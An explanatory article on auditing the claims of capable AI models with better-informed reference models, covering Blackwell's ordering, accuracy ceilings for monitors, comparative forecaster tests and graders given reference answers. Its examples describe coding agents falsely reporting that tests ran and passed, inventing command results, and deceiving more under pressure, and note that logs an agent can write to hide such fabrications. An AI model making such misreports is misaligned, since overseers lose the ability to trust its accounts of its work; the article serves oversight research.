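# Using Better-Informed Reference Models to Check the Claims of Larger AI Models

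## What it means for one model to be better informed than another

Large language models make many claims that the people who rely on them cannot easily check, such as that a file contains a certain figure, that an experiment had a certain result, or that a program works. One way to check such a claim is to use a second model that has evidence about it, even if that model is smaller and less capable overall. The model being checked is the *audited model*, and the model with the evidence is the *reference model*. The *auditor*, which can be a model, a person or a program, judges the claim. The method draws on older work in statistics about comparing sources of evidence, and its value depends on how far good evidence can make up for modest ability.

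Suppose a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, finishes a job and falsely reports that it ran the test suite and that all tests passed. Nothing in the report's wording shows that this is false. A far weaker model has the log of every command the agent issued, and the log contains no test run. The weaker model could not have written the code and may not be able to follow it, but it only needs to search the log for a test command. This check does not even require a model. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) looked for claims of this kind using counts and fixed lists of strings.

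*Information* is what a model has seen, and *capability* is what it can work out from what it has seen. If a report omits a command that the log records, a more capable auditor that reads only the report is worse placed than a less capable one that reads the log, because it can't recover the command by reasoning about the report. By contrast, an auditor checking a claim that a long mathematical proof has no gap has everything it needs on the page, so if it misses a gap, it lacks capability.

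*Privileged information* is information that the auditor or reference model has and the audited model lacks, such as unpublished results. The command log is a borderline case because the agent issued the commands and usually still has them in its context, so the log only gives the weaker model the same information about them. The *capability gap* is the difference in general ability between two models, which researchers often approximate by size or benchmark score.

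### Blackwell's ordering

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) gave "better informed" an exact meaning. It treats any source of evidence as an experiment, meaning a set of possible observations with a probability for each under every state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every decision and every way of valuing the outcomes, someone using the first could achieve any result they could achieve using the second.

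Equivalently, A is at least as well informed as B if B's evidence is a degraded copy, or *garbling*, of A's. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes this as PM = Q, where P and Q are tables giving the probability of each observation in each state for A and B respectively, and M is a rule for scrambling P's observations into Q's. The rule must be the same in every state. If it introduced errors only when the claim was false, the errors themselves would be evidence about the claim.

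Suppose model A has the command log and model B has a note about whether the log contains a test run, and the note is wrong, at random, one time in five. A can do anything B can, because A could write such a note from the log and act on it. For a claim that is either true or false, Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that the comparison depends only on two kinds of error, flagging a true claim and missing a false one. A is at least as well informed as B if, for any rate at which B flags true claims, A can match that rate and catch at least as many false claims.

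One model is clearly better informed than another if it has all of the other's information and more. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) treats ranking such cases this way as a property that any ordering of evidence should have. Two models are seldom related like this. A small model trained on a hospital's unpublished trial data may have information about the trial's result that a frontier model lacks, while the frontier model has far more information about pharmacology. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that if model A's evidence is strictly better for one decision and model B's for another, neither is a garbling of the other. Blackwell's order therefore does not rank them. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls the order "quite demanding" and notes that many experiments are not comparable under it.

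The solution is to compare the models on particular questions. Pruss (2025), in *And one more post on comparing experiments*, compares experiments relative to a chosen set of questions and counts only how each experiment affects beliefs about those questions. The small model may be better informed than the large one about how the trial came out. Anyone who has the log is better informed about whether the tests ran than someone who has only the report. "Better informed" therefore applies to particular claims, and it is a mistake to extend it to whole models.

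A *head-to-head test* scores two models on the same questions and ranks them, but it does not show that either model is correct. Such tests often use the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the outcome that occurred. The difference between two models' log scores on an outcome is the logarithm of their *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability one model gave to that outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. *Calibration*, by contrast, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If 98% of claims in some setting are true, a model that assigns 98% to every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities do not distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

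### Errors, fabrications and lies

An agent that runs a test suite and misreads the summary has made an *error*. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, also describe an agent that added four to-do files to an existing six and reported fourteen. A *fabrication* is a claim that a model presents as known or done without any basis or despite evidence against it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) lists two forms. In one, the agent registers that a call failed but presents it as a success. In the other, it claims to have run a command that appears nowhere in the record and invents the result.

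A fabrication can also be true by luck. In the opening case, the log refutes only one of the agent's two claims. The agent did not run the tests, but they might still pass. Yang and colleagues separate claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond the records, since an unsupported claim is not necessarily false.

A *lie* requires a belief. Under the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when they tell someone else something they think is false, intending to be believed. The statement can be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the comrade is elsewhere. The prisoner has lied even though the comrade happens to be there.

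*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a language model's lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, without requiring an intention to deceive. The belief is hard to establish. The paper surveys seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and finds limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model that has learned to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might produce the words by reflex. Showing that a model has a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so any test of a lie detector is partly circular.

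Fabrication is the more workable target because identifying it doesn't require inferring intent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts a final response as an overclaim if it reports work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. This method requires a record of what happened. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), no tool could settle whether a past transfer of goods among the trading agents had taken place, so poor memory and misrepresentation looked the same from outside.

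### Where the information sits

An auditor's information can be in its weights, in its prompt, or in a record it can consult. The location makes no difference in Blackwell's terms, but in practice it affects how reliably the auditor retrieves the information.

An auditor cannot point to a source for what it learned in training, and may recall it for one phrasing of a question but not another. It is often uncertain whether a given document reached the weights at all. One way to find out is to plant a *canary*, a unique string or invented fact, in the training data and check whether the model later produces it. Information in the prompt is easier to confirm because anyone can read the prompt, though the auditor may still fail to use it. A record such as a command log can be far longer than any prompt, so the auditor has to know what to search for. The record must also be one that the audited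 agent cannot write to. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while an outside log exposed all of them.

### The ceiling that evidence sets

An auditor's performance is usually measured by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims passed, so that guessing scores 50%. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives an upper limit on the balanced accuracy any auditor could achieve with a given body of evidence. The paper studies monitors that read a single transcript to see whether one customer's data has leaked to another, but its proof does not depend on any facts about leaks.

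Write P₀ for the distribution of what the auditor sees when claims are true, and P₁ for the distribution when they are false. Any auditor, however clever, amounts to a rule that sorts possible observations into those it passes and those it flags. Let A be the set it passes. It then passes a share P₀(A) of the true claims and flags a share 1 − P₁(A) of the false ones, and its balanced accuracy is

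½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The *total variation distance*, TV, is the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take for any choice of A. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well one observation can tell the two distributions apart. So

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

An auditor reaches the ceiling if it flags a claim whenever what it sees is more probable under P₁ than under P₀. This rule also uses a likelihood ratio, but between two states of the world instead of two models. Xu acknowledges that the inequality is classical; the new part is using it to measure how much of the available signal a monitor fails to use.

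If fabricated reports look just like honest ones, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0 and the ceiling on the auditor's accuracy is 50%. If the auditor also has the log, and it lacks a test run for 95% of false claims and 5% of true ones, TV is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and the ceiling is 95%. In the other 5% of false claims, an unrelated command looks like a test run, and in the 5% of true claims without a logged run, the test ran on another machine. If the auditor has only a note about whether the log shows a run, and the note is wrong one time in five, the auditor reads "no run" for 77% of false claims and 23% of true ones. TV drops to 0.54 and the ceiling to 77%.

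Some proposals, such as debate between models, try to strengthen a weak judge without changing the evidence. Xu argues that none of them can help when TV = 0, because even an arbitrarily strong judge would do no better than chance. The argument is sound, but exact zeros are probably rare outside constructed examples. Real fabrications may be vaguer than honest reports, or suspiciously tidy, and a capable auditor could notice this where a weak one would not.

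A high ceiling, on the other hand, promises a weak auditor nothing. Valid and invalid proofs are different texts, so for the claim that a proof has no gap TV is 1 and the ceiling is 100%, which is no comfort to an auditor that cannot follow the proof. Xu therefore splits an auditor's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts. Let TV_H be the largest separation that any rule open to the auditor could achieve, given what it knows. Then

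1 − balanced accuracy = (½ − ½ TV) + ½ (TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½ TV_H − balanced accuracy).

The terms represent, in order, what no one could have seen in the evidence, what the auditor did not know, and what it failed to use. In the example of the log with TV = 0.9, suppose that some projects start their tests from a script with an uninformative name. An auditor that does not know those names can separate the cases only to a TV of 0.7. If it also reads carelessly and scores 80%, it loses 20 points: 5 that no auditor could have gained from that log, 10 because it did not know the script names, and 5 because it read carelessly. Better evidence would recover the first 5 points, a list of script names the next 10, and clearer instructions or a more capable model the last 5.

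Xu holds that most of the shortfall in current monitors is not due to a lack of capability, and reports that adding one sentence naming what to check closed 61% of the shortfall in a test on seven models. This fits the opening case, where the procedure is trivial once someone has stated it. But the result does not rule out capability as a partial cause, because the same term can include both an auditor that could have applied a rule but didn't and one that couldn't, and Xu does not explain the remaining 39%.

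### Rare fabrications and false alarms

Balanced accuracy gives true and false claims equal weight, but most settings do not have equal numbers of each. Suppose 2% of claims are fabrications and the auditor is right 95% of the time on both fabricated and honest claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 19 of the 20 fabrications and 49 of the 980 honest claims. Only 19 of its 68 flags, about 28%, are correct.

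The result depends heavily on which errors the auditor makes. All three auditors below have a balanced accuracy of 95%.

| Fabrications caught | Honest claims flagged | Alarms per 1,000 claims | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 68 | 28% |
| 90% | 0% | 18 | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 118 | 17% |

The auditor is in the second row if the log records every real test run but sometimes contains an entry that only looks like one, and in the third row if the log has no misleading entries but misses one real run in ten. So when fabrications are rare, completeness matters more than the absence of misleading entries.

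Whether 2% is the right figure depends on what one counts and on the circumstances. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real work with coding agents. Yang and colleagues used the same collection but counted any false or unsupported claim about the work, and found at least one in 37.24% of 435 reports. In *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 2.2% of tool-use tasks under neutral instructions and in 36.8% when the task added pressure, incentives or similar inducements. At a rate of 37%, about 92% of alarms from the auditor that is right 95% of the time would be correct.

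A detector's precision depends on how common unfaithful claims are, so a published figure does not carry over to a setting with a different base rate. The detector that Yang and colleagues built catches 87% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flags a little over 2% of faithful ones. On their sample, 91% of its alarms were correct, which implies that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, about 44% of its alarms would be correct.

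An alarm that is right 28% of the time is still useful, because flagged claims are fourteen times as likely as average to be fabrications, and only about one in 930 of the claims that pass is a fabrication. But it doesn't justify an automatic penalty. If a second auditor with the same accuracy checks the 68 flagged claims against independent evidence, about 88% of the alarms it confirms will be correct. Rereading the same log would not achieve this, because a test run on another machine would be missing from it both times.

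## Ranking two forecasters when neither knows the truth

An auditor with a command log can look up whether a test run took place, but many claims have no such record yet. A model may give a 90% chance that a drug trial will succeed, or that a program will pass tests nobody has run. The auditor then has only the stated probabilities and, later, the outcomes. Since the 1980s, statisticians and economists have studied what someone who knows nothing about the subject can conclude from this information. They found that such a person can learn very little about a single forecaster but a good deal by comparing two.

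### The trouble with testing one forecaster

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proposed testing forecasters on their calibration. For instance, unemployment should rise in about 40% of the months for which a forecaster gave a 40% chance of a rise. Forecasters who know the true probabilities pass this test in the long run. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that forecasters who know nothing can pass it too, whatever happens to unemployment, if they choose their forecasts partly at random.

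The forecaster needs randomness because any fixed forecasting rule is badly calibrated on some sequence of outcomes. Suppose it rains exactly when the rule gives a chance of rain below 50%. Then it rains after every low forecast and never after a high one. A forecaster who draws the number at random avoids this problem, since the weather cannot depend on a draw that has not happened yet. Suppose rain has come slightly too often after forecasts of 40% and slightly too rarely after forecasts of 50%. The forecaster tosses a weighted coin to choose between the two. Rain then improves the record if the coin chose 50% and worsens it if the coin chose 40%, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right weights, the gains and losses roughly cancel on average, so the forecaster stays close to calibrated without learning anything about the weather.

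Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to a broad class of tests. If a test in this class reliably passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, explain this kind of result as a game between the forecaster and nature, meaning whatever process generates the outcomes. For every process, the true forecast passes the test. A minimax theorem then guarantees that a single random mixture of forecasts does almost as well against every process. So if the test passes true experts 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can get as close to 95% as they like.

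*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs an exception, a test that rarely rejects the truth and that no random strategy can be sure of passing. But according to *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), any such test must use predictions that depend on data not yet observed. An auditor would have to ask what the forecaster would predict next month under each way this month might turn out, which would be a lot of work for a person but fairly easy for a language model. Such a test still doesn't help much, because *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* also shows that an ignorant forecaster can delay rejection past any date fixed in advance on any test that accepts the truth.

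Training a model to do well on a calibration test could reward the same hedging between nearby numbers, even if nobody planned the deception.

### What a second forecaster adds

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that testing an ignorant forecaster is very different when someone who knows the true probabilities is also forecasting. The paper's test favours whichever forecaster gave the higher probability to what happened. It requires no prior knowledge of the true probabilities and no hypothetical predictions, and it reaches any chosen level of precision within a fixed, finite time.

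Suppose a fair coin decides each day whether the chance of rain is 90% or 10%. To someone who never sees the coin, every day has a 50% chance. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and without a better informed rival, we can't tell from the record that this forecaster is ignorant. A second forecaster, who sees the coin, says 90% or 10% and gains on the first by an average of about 0.37 nats a day (nats are the units of the log score when the logarithm is natural). After about eight days, on average, the likelihood ratio favours the second forecaster by 20 to 1. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that this is why the single-forecaster paradox disappears. When nature picks a process at random, a lone forecaster can treat the mixture as just another process, but a rival who knows which process nature picked exposes the difference.

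Strategy is also of little use against a rival who has the true probabilities. Say that this rival gives rain its true probability p, and that the ignorant forecaster says q. Rain, which has probability p, multiplies the ignorant forecaster's likelihood ratio by q/p. A dry day, which has probability 1 − p, multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The average multiplier is

p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

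The ratio starts at 1 and never grows on average, however the ignorant forecaster chooses q. Since the ratio is never negative and averages at most 1, the ignorant forecaster has at most a 5% chance of being 20 to 1 ahead on any given day. The chance of ever getting that far ahead is also at most 5%.

As Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) summarise the theorem in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, either the test identifies the informed forecaster or the uninformed one's forecasts end up close to the informed one's. The second outcome is harmless for someone who only wants good forecasts, but it matters more to an auditor who wants to know which model has evidence. A frontier model that has never seen a hospital's trial data might work out the likely results from general pharmacology and tie with a small model trained on the data. It could also tie by copying the small model's forecasts if it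 saw them before giving its own, so an auditor should collect both sets at the same time.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends calibration to compare forecasters. Its *cross-calibration* test groups periods by the pair of forecasts made and checks each forecaster's calibration within every group. If one forecaster says 40% and another says 30% in the same periods, the outcome cannot occur in both 40% and 30% of them, so at least one must fail if they keep disagreeing this way indefinitely. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside such an expert fails for all but a "small" set of true processes.

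"Small" here is a topological term for a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Such a set can still have high probability, so the theorem does not give the chance of passing by luck. Cross-calibration also needs a lot of data. With ten probability bands for each of two forecasters, there are 100 possible pairs of bands, and a few hundred outcomes would leave most pairs nearly empty.

A forecaster can also pass the test despite any finite number of mistakes. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, imagine one forecaster who is certain that the outcomes will be 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, and another who is certain that they will all be 1. If the first outcome is 0 and every later outcome is 1, the second forecaster is proved wrong immediately, but both still pass because they agree from the second period onwards.

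### A rank that certifies neither forecaster

Kavaler and Smorodinsky's 2019 test does not assume that either forecaster knows the truth. Let f(history) be the probability that forecaster f gave to everything that has happened so far, which is the product of the probabilities f gave to each outcome in turn. Define g(history) in the same way for the other forecaster. The rank of f is

f(history) / (f(history) + g(history)),

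and the rank of g is whatever remains, so the two add up to 1. If both forecasters gave the history a probability of zero, each gets ½. Dividing one rank by the other gives the likelihood ratio, so a forecaster who is 20 to 1 ahead has a rank of 20/21, or about 0.95.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky illustrate the rank with an example in which a fair coin decides whether it rains. One forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%, so both are wrong. Suppose it rains on five of the first ten days. The likelihood ratio is (0.6 × 0.4)⁵ / (0.1 × 0.9)⁵, or about 135, and the 60% forecaster's rank is 0.993. This rank is the probability that the forecaster is right only for someone who started out sure that one of the two was right and had no idea which. The 60% forecaster would lose to a third forecaster who said 50%, though the odds would take about 147 days on average to reach 20 to 1. Both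 original forecasters would eventually fail cross-calibration with bands narrower than ten percentage points.

The formula follows almost entirely from three axioms. A test must be *anonymous*, meaning that swapping the forecasters swaps their ranks, so a model gets no credit for its size or reputation. It must also be *error-free*, which limits how far a forecaster who is right can expect to fall behind. For any ε below ½, and any set A of histories on which f's rank settles below ε, the axiom requires that

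f(A) ≤ [ε / (1 − ε)] · g(A).

If ε is 1/21, the fraction in brackets is 1/20, so f has at most a 5% chance of ending up more than 20 to 1 behind if it is right.

A test that gave both forecasters ½ forever would satisfy these two axioms but be useless. The third axiom, that a test be *reasonable*, rules it out. Suppose g gives a set of histories more than (1 − ε)/ε times the probability that f gives it. Then f's rank must settle below ε on some part of that set to which g gives positive probability.

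Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test is anonymous and reasonable but not error-free, because it picks a winner even when the lead is narrow. Suppose g is certain every outcome will be 1, while f gives 90% to a 1 on the first day and agrees with g from then on. If f is right, there is a 90% chance that the outcomes are all 1s, in which case the test picks g on a likelihood ratio of just 1.11. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test gives f a rank of 0.474 after the first day, and the rank stays at that value, which fairly reflects how little evidence there is.

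They prove that their test is essentially unique. If an anonymous and reasonable test settles on different ranks from theirs, and either forecaster gives this a positive probability, the test is not error-free. The theorem covers only the ranks a test eventually settles on. Another test may approach the same limits more slowly, so the axioms do not determine the rank after, say, 20 outcomes, which is what an auditor would use.

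### Why no error-free test always decides

Suppose that two forecasters disagree only about the first day, when one gives a 60% chance of rain and the other 40%. The first day's outcome gives one of them a rank of 0.6, and nothing that happens later can change it. Whichever forecaster is right, the first day could be wet or dry, so a test that always named the right one would have to name both forecasters after either outcome. It can name only one, so it must sometimes name the wrong forecaster or give no verdict.

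Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove this in general. If g rules out everything that f rules out, an error-free test must have some chance of being inconclusive even when f is right. A test that always identifies the right forecaster exists only for sets of forecasters in which an infinite record would distinguish any two with certainty. A forecaster who always gives a 60% chance of rain and one who always gives 40% form such a set, because the long-run frequency of rain distinguishes them.

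An auditor therefore needs the two models to keep disagreeing. The 2019 paper shows that, for any level of accuracy, an uninformed forecaster can differ noticeably from a correct one for at most K periods without falling far behind, where K is the same for every pair of forecasters. Only periods of noticeable disagreement count towards K, so a thousand questions on which both models assign a probability of 99% would add nothing.

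### How many outcomes a verdict takes

Suppose that 70% of a certain kind of claim are true. A small reference model gives each claim 65%, and a large audited model gives each 90%. When a claim turns out true, the small model falls behind by 0.325 nats, which is the logarithm of 0.90/0.65. When a claim turns out false, it gains 1.253 nats, the logarithm of 0.35/0.10. On average it gains

0.7 × (−0.325) + 0.3 × 1.253 ≈ 0.148 nats per outcome.

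Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a lead of about 3.0 nats, which the small model reaches after about 20 outcomes on average, but results vary widely. If exactly 6 of the 20 claims are false, the expected number, the odds are 19 to 1 in the small model's favor. The large model is ahead if 4 or fewer are false, which happens about 24% of the time, and it is ahead by 20 to 1 about 3.5% of the time. An auditor who stops at 20 outcomes should therefore expect to prefer the worse model fairly often. After 100 outcomes, the chance that the large model leads at all is below 2%.

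The small model is also wrong. A third model that forecast 70% would beat it by only 0.0056 nats per outcome, so it would take more than 500 outcomes on average for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in the third model's favor.

The small model's win also does not show that it has better information. Each model gives every claim the same probability, so neither distinguishes true claims from false ones. The large model loses only because it is overconfident. If an auditor adjusted both models' probabilities to match their track records, both would assign 70% to every claim and they would tie. To learn whether better information explains a win, an auditor should compare the models again after making this adjustment.

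### Better information can lose

The opposite can also happen. Suppose a fair coin decides each outcome, and a small model has a hint that is right 70% of the time. A large model without the hint assigns 50% to each side, so its log score is −0.693 on every outcome. The small model's score depends on the probability it assigns to the hinted side.

| Stated confidence in the hint | Average log score | Lead over the large model, per outcome | Average number of outcomes to reach 20 to 1 |
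|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.611 | +0.082 | 36, in the small model's favour |
| 80% | −0.639 | +0.054 | 55, in the small model's favour |
| 90% | −0.765 | −0.071 | 42, against the small model |
| 99% | −1.389 | −0.695 | 4, against the small model |

The small model breaks even with the coin-flip forecast at a stated confidence of about 86%. Above that, it would score better by ignoring its hint. At 99%, a handful of outcomes is enough to make it look much worse than the other model, even though it is the only one with any evidence. A score based on squared error makes the penalty milder but doesn't reverse the result. The average squared error is 0.21 at a stated 70%, 0.25 for the coin-flip forecast and 0.29 at a stated 99%.

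In Blackwell's terms, the small model is strictly better informed in all four rows. His comparison assumes that whoever uses the evidence knows how reliable it is, and someone who knew that "99%" from this model meant 70% could correct for it and lose nothing. The log score uses the stated number without that correction. So a reference model needs to be well informed and also well calibrated on the kind of claim the auditor is checking.

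An auditor can correct poor calibration by replacing each probability the model gives with how often the model was right when it gave that probability in the past. This requires many past claims of the same kind, separate from those in the head-to-head test. If the model assigned 99% to ten claims and seven were true, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on such claims runs from about 35% to 93%. With 70 true out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 79%.

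If a model is certain and wrong, for instance by giving 0% to a claim that turns out to be true, f(history) becomes zero and stays there, however good the rest of its record is. Capping the probabilities before scoring them, at 99.9% for example, avoids this.

### Ignorant pairs and unsettled claims

A forecaster who has the true probabilities has at most a 5% chance of falling 20 to 1 behind. If neither forecaster has them, much of that protection disappears. According to *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016), *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) shows that two forecasters who know nothing can each pass a comparative test without coordinating, however long the record grows. Feinberg and Stewart have a partly opposing result. Under a stricter version of cross-calibration, two forecasters almost never both pass, even if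 neither is a true expert, but the stricter test also fails some true experts. The two findings may well be compatible, since the stricter test gives up the guarantee that true experts will pass, which is what makes other tests vulnerable. For an auditor, a win against an ignorant rival is therefore no evidence of knowledge.

Every test described so far also needs known outcomes. Forecasts of research results suit these tests because publication eventually reveals the outcome. But the claims that get settled may be the easy ones, so a ranking based on them may not hold for the rest. Peer prediction, which scores models against one another's answers, is meant to work without outcomes.

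A further problem is that related claims can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the models that say 65% and 90% assess 20 claims about a single file before anyone checks any of them. If the file is corrupt, all 20 claims may be false for the same reason. Multiplying the likelihoods would then give odds of about 76 billion to 1 in the small model's favour, but if the 20 results are counted as one observation, the odds are only 3.5 to 1.

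Some economists try to avoid the need for long records by watching whether a forecaster accepts a bet. Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that pays a forecaster the difference between their score and a rival's, plus a small bonus. The score is a version of the Brier score, which is based on squared error. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities expects to earn at least the bonus. Suppose another forecaster thinks the chance of rain is either 20% or 80% and has no idea which. The safest forecast is 50%, and its expected score is 0.18 worse than that of a rival who knows the truth. With a bonus of 0.1, the uninformed forecaster faces an expected loss of 0.08 in the worst case and refuses. The contract therefore works with a single data point, because the decision to accept separates the two forecasters and the outcome only determines the payment. The bonus in their proof is too high.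 It is half the squared distance between the two candidate forecasts, or 0.36 here, and the uninformed forecaster would accept. The bonus has to be less than a quarter of the squared distance, or 0.18.

The contract relies on strong assumptions. The uninformed forecaster must care only about the worst case and must think the rival might know the truth. If the two forecasters give identical forecasts, both collect the bonus and the contract can't distinguish between them.

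Whitmeyer and Zhang's *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2026) needs no rival forecaster because it defines an expert as someone who can find things out. Their contract pays a fixed sum, asks the forecaster to name the outcome they think least likely, and charges a penalty if that outcome occurs. In their example, one of two outcomes has a 75% chance, and a pilot study identifies it correctly 75% of the time. Suppose the payment is 35 and the penalty is 80. A forecaster who has no study and thinks both outcomes equally likely expects to lose 5 and refuses. A forecaster who can run the study pays the penalty only 37.5% of the time and expects to make 5, before the cost of the study. But someone who is wrongly confident will still accept, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can make every charlatan refuse while every expert accepts. Their definition of expertise is a better fit for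 an auditor that can consult a record than for one whose information is all in its weights. Neither paper gives any reason to think that a language model would respond to payments and penalties in this way.

### Options that nobody tries

Two forecasts of the same event are easier to compare than two recommended actions because we can score both forecasts against a single outcome. Different actions may not share an outcome. If a coding agent applies one fix and a critic prefers another, only the agent's fix produces a result.

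*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and an adviser in this position. One has all of the other's information, plus enough more to make strictly better choices, and each cares only about winning the test. If the two choose at the same time, a simple scoring rule identifies the better informed one in the long run. With two options, the rule adds the value of the result to the decision-maker's score when the choices match and subtracts it when they differ. The decision-maker wins if the average score is not negative.

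The drawback is that the decision-maker now tries to match the adviser instead of choosing well. Suppose both know that one option is worth 9 and the other 1. In equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the better option only one time in ten. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better informed agent can guarantee more than half the value of good decisions, and choosing at random already achieves half.

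If one agent chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring rule can identify the better informed agent in general. A rule can do so when one option is safe, with a known result, and the other is risky, but only if the adviser speaks before the decision-maker. A critic who reviews a coding agent's finished work speaks second, so this exception doesn't apply. The critic may know that a riskier fix would have been better, but if the agent chose the safe one, the outcome won't show that the critic was right.

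## Small graders that are given the answer

An auditor that has the correct answer can compare each claim with it directly, so it doesn't need a long record of forecasts. Most of the evidence on this case comes from research on *graders*, models that score other models' answers. Developers want cheap graders, and the newest models are often more capable than any grader available to check them.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a grader without the answer is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting the grader's biases statistically can at best halve the number of answers that people have to label.

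Some answers give the grader new information, such as a passage reporting a trial's result. Others only make up for the grader's limited capability, such as a worked solution to a maths problem that a more capable grader could solve unaided.

### Reference answers and guidelines

In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave graders several kinds of privileged information, including reference solutions, rating guidelines and descriptions of images. The clearest test of a weak grader used Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Flash compared answers from GPT-4 Turbo and from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger model in Flash's family. The table shows the Spearman correlation between Flash's ratings and the average of about five human raters, and the same figures for Pro as a grader. Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they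 are unrelated.

| What the grader had | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Question, image and answers only | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Guideline | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and guideline | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| Both, and a description of the image | 0.578 | 0.638 |

Flash with the reference answer did far better than Pro without it. Pro's greater capability made no difference when neither grader had privileged information, but it added about 0.03 when both had only the guideline to value correctness over length, and 0.06 to 0.08 when both had the reference. The guideline did almost nothing for Flash on its own but added 0.08 once Flash also had the reference, presumably because Flash could then tell which answer was correct. These gains in agreement with the human raters are probably somewhat inflated, because the raters saw the same reference answers.

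The result on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, is less relevant to auditing. Graders pick which of two responses people preferred, and the privileged information was mostly general guidelines. With this information, Flash's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 88.0% and Pro's from 88.1% to 94.4%, so Flash with it only matched Pro without it. For the chat and safety categories, Pro wrote the guidelines after seeing 20 rated responses of each type, and the graders applied them to every prompt of that type. The graders may have learned which kinds of responses were preferred in this benchmark more than which responses were true.

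Olympiad mathematics is a harder test, since GPT-4 Turbo solved only about 10% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues compared the graders' ratings of 136 pairs of solutions with those of human experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best grader, and the reference solutions raised its correlation with the experts from 0.34 to 0.71. The lightweight models Flash and Gemma 2 27B did better with the reference solutions than any grader did without them.

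Sonnet, the best grader, had also written one of the two solutions in every pair, so it was judging its own work. Reference answers may not remove this kind of bias. On Vibe-Eval, a preference for its own answers could account for 43.3% of Pro's grading errors without privileged information and 45.5% with it. These are shares of the errors that remained, though, so the number of errors that favored Pro's own answers may still have fallen.

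Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had graders judge whether answers were correct rather than which answer was better. Six models answered 200 questions, mostly on business and finance, and three annotators marked each answer right or wrong. Five of the models then acted as graders. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the annotators more closely when given human-written reference answers than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones.

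A small grader given the answer outperforms a large one without it mainly on questions the large one can't answer itself. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question it had itself got wrong, its kappa was 0.30 without a reference and 0.83 with a human-written one. Qwen, the smaller grader, scored 0.21 without a reference and 0.63 with one on the questions it had got wrong. On questions GPT-4o could answer, it scored 0.78 without a reference. The comparison between the two graders is rough because they missed different questions.

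Asking GPT-4o to write its own reference first lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 on the questions it had got wrong. Its reference would usually repeat its original mistake. Whether a reference is right matters more than who wrote it, since GPT-4o's references worked about as well as human ones after people had checked them. But unchecked references can be poor. In MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, 15 of the 40 maths and reasoning references GPT-4 wrote were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3.

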